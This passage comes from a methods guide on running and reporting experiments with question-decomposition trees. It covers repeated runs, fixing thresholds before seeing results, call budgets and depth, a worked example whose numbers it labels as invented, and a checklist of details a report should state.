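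A low *p* value from one run can be misleading even with more questions. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) compared two ways for AI agents to share warnings about failed attempts. On the first attempt there were no warnings to share, so the two should have performed alike. They differed by 18 percentage points on 100 tasks, with a corrected *p* of 0.012. In a second run, the difference was 3 points in the opposite direction. An experimenter who finds that depth 3 beats depth 2 should therefore repeat both conditions before explaining the result.

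### Fix thresholds before seeing the results

Before the film-review experiment, Ought had set a threshold based on past work, but the set-up had changed too much for that number to be useful, so it chose its settings after seeing the data. Choosing afterwards can exaggerate accuracy, because the setting that scores best among many owes part of its score to luck. With 49 trees, a measured accuracy of about 60 per cent has a standard error of 7 percentage points. If ten settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 11 points better than it was. Settings applied to the same trees have correlated errors, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but it can easily exceed the four-point difference between Ought's two depths.

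The experimenter can use some of the trees to choose the settings, the number of votes, the rule for scoring unfinished trees and when to stop collecting data, then test those choices on the rest. Searching through many tree designs also risks finding a false gain. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 team designs with no real advantage, failing to account for the search produced a false gain 24.6 per cent of the time.

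### An invented experiment

The following numbers are invented. Workers answer multiple-choice questions with four options, using full three-way trees and two calls for every question that has subquestions. Without errors, trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and 4 would answer 40, 65, 80 and 85 per cent of the questions correctly. Each call has a 0.5 per cent chance of going wrong, and one wrong call spoils the answer. If enough calls are left after building the tree, at least three workers vote on every call. If a tree runs out of calls, its answer is a guess.

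| Depth | Calls for one full tree | Accuracy with 20 calls, % | With 60 calls, % | With 180 calls, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 17 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | 53 | 25, out of calls | 61 | 80 |
| 4 | 161 | 25, out of calls | 25, out of calls | 38 |

At depth 1, nine times as many calls make no difference to accuracy, while deeper trees do much better with the same 180 calls, so the depth limit is too small. At depth 3, the limit on total calls is too small, since accuracy rises from 25 to 61 and then to 80 per cent as that limit grows. The log would record that every tree in the 25 per cent group ran out of calls.

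With 180 calls, going from depth 3 to depth 4 lowers accuracy from 80 to 38 per cent, even though no tree runs out of calls. The deeper tree could answer more questions, but it uses 161 calls, any of which can be wrong, and does not have enough left for votes. By the error formula, the chance that all 161 are correct is 0.995^161, or 45 per cent. Taking three votes on every call would use 483 calls and raise accuracy to 84 per cent. Because more calls help at both depths, the experimenter needs the log to tell the two cases apart.

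| Pattern | Accuracy | Log | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth too small | Flat as calls increase, higher in deeper trees at the same total | Last-level workers wanted to ask more | Add a level and keep the total fixed |
| Total too small | Rises with more calls at the same depth | Branches ran out of calls | Reopen them with more budget |
| Errors outrun the gain from depth | Falls as depth increases at the same total | Branches finished but gave wrong answers | Add votes, or let oracles replace some answers |

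Comparing depths that use different numbers of calls would be misleading here. Depth 3 with 180 calls scores 20 percentage points higher than depth 2 with 20 calls, but when both have 60 calls, depth 2 scores four points higher. Detecting that four-point difference would take about 2,280 separate questions per depth, whereas 136 per depth would be enough to distinguish 65 from 80 per cent.

If accuracy stays low when the experimenter adds depth, calls and votes, but one worker with the same total time answers correctly, the question is probably hard for these workers to decompose. Someone may still find a better way to split it.

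### What a report should state

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a seven-item card for comparisons between groups and single models. A report on question trees needs some further details:

- the depth, branching and total-call limits, how the experimenters counted depth, and which limits the workers could see
- the time and text allowed per call, and the calls, tokens and hours that each condition used, including votes and the work of splitting and combining
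- how many branches hit each limit, and how unfinished trees were scored
- how the experimenters chose branches to reopen, how much budget they added, and what happened to reruns with the old budget
- which subquestions oracles answered, who chose them and what the oracles knew
- which resource was equal across conditions, and the results for one worker and for workers in sequence
- the number of root questions and complete runs, whether conditions shared questions, and the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect
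- every threshold, voting rule and stopping rule, when the experimenters fixed it, and how many alternatives they tried
- anything they did not measure, marked as unknown instead of estimated
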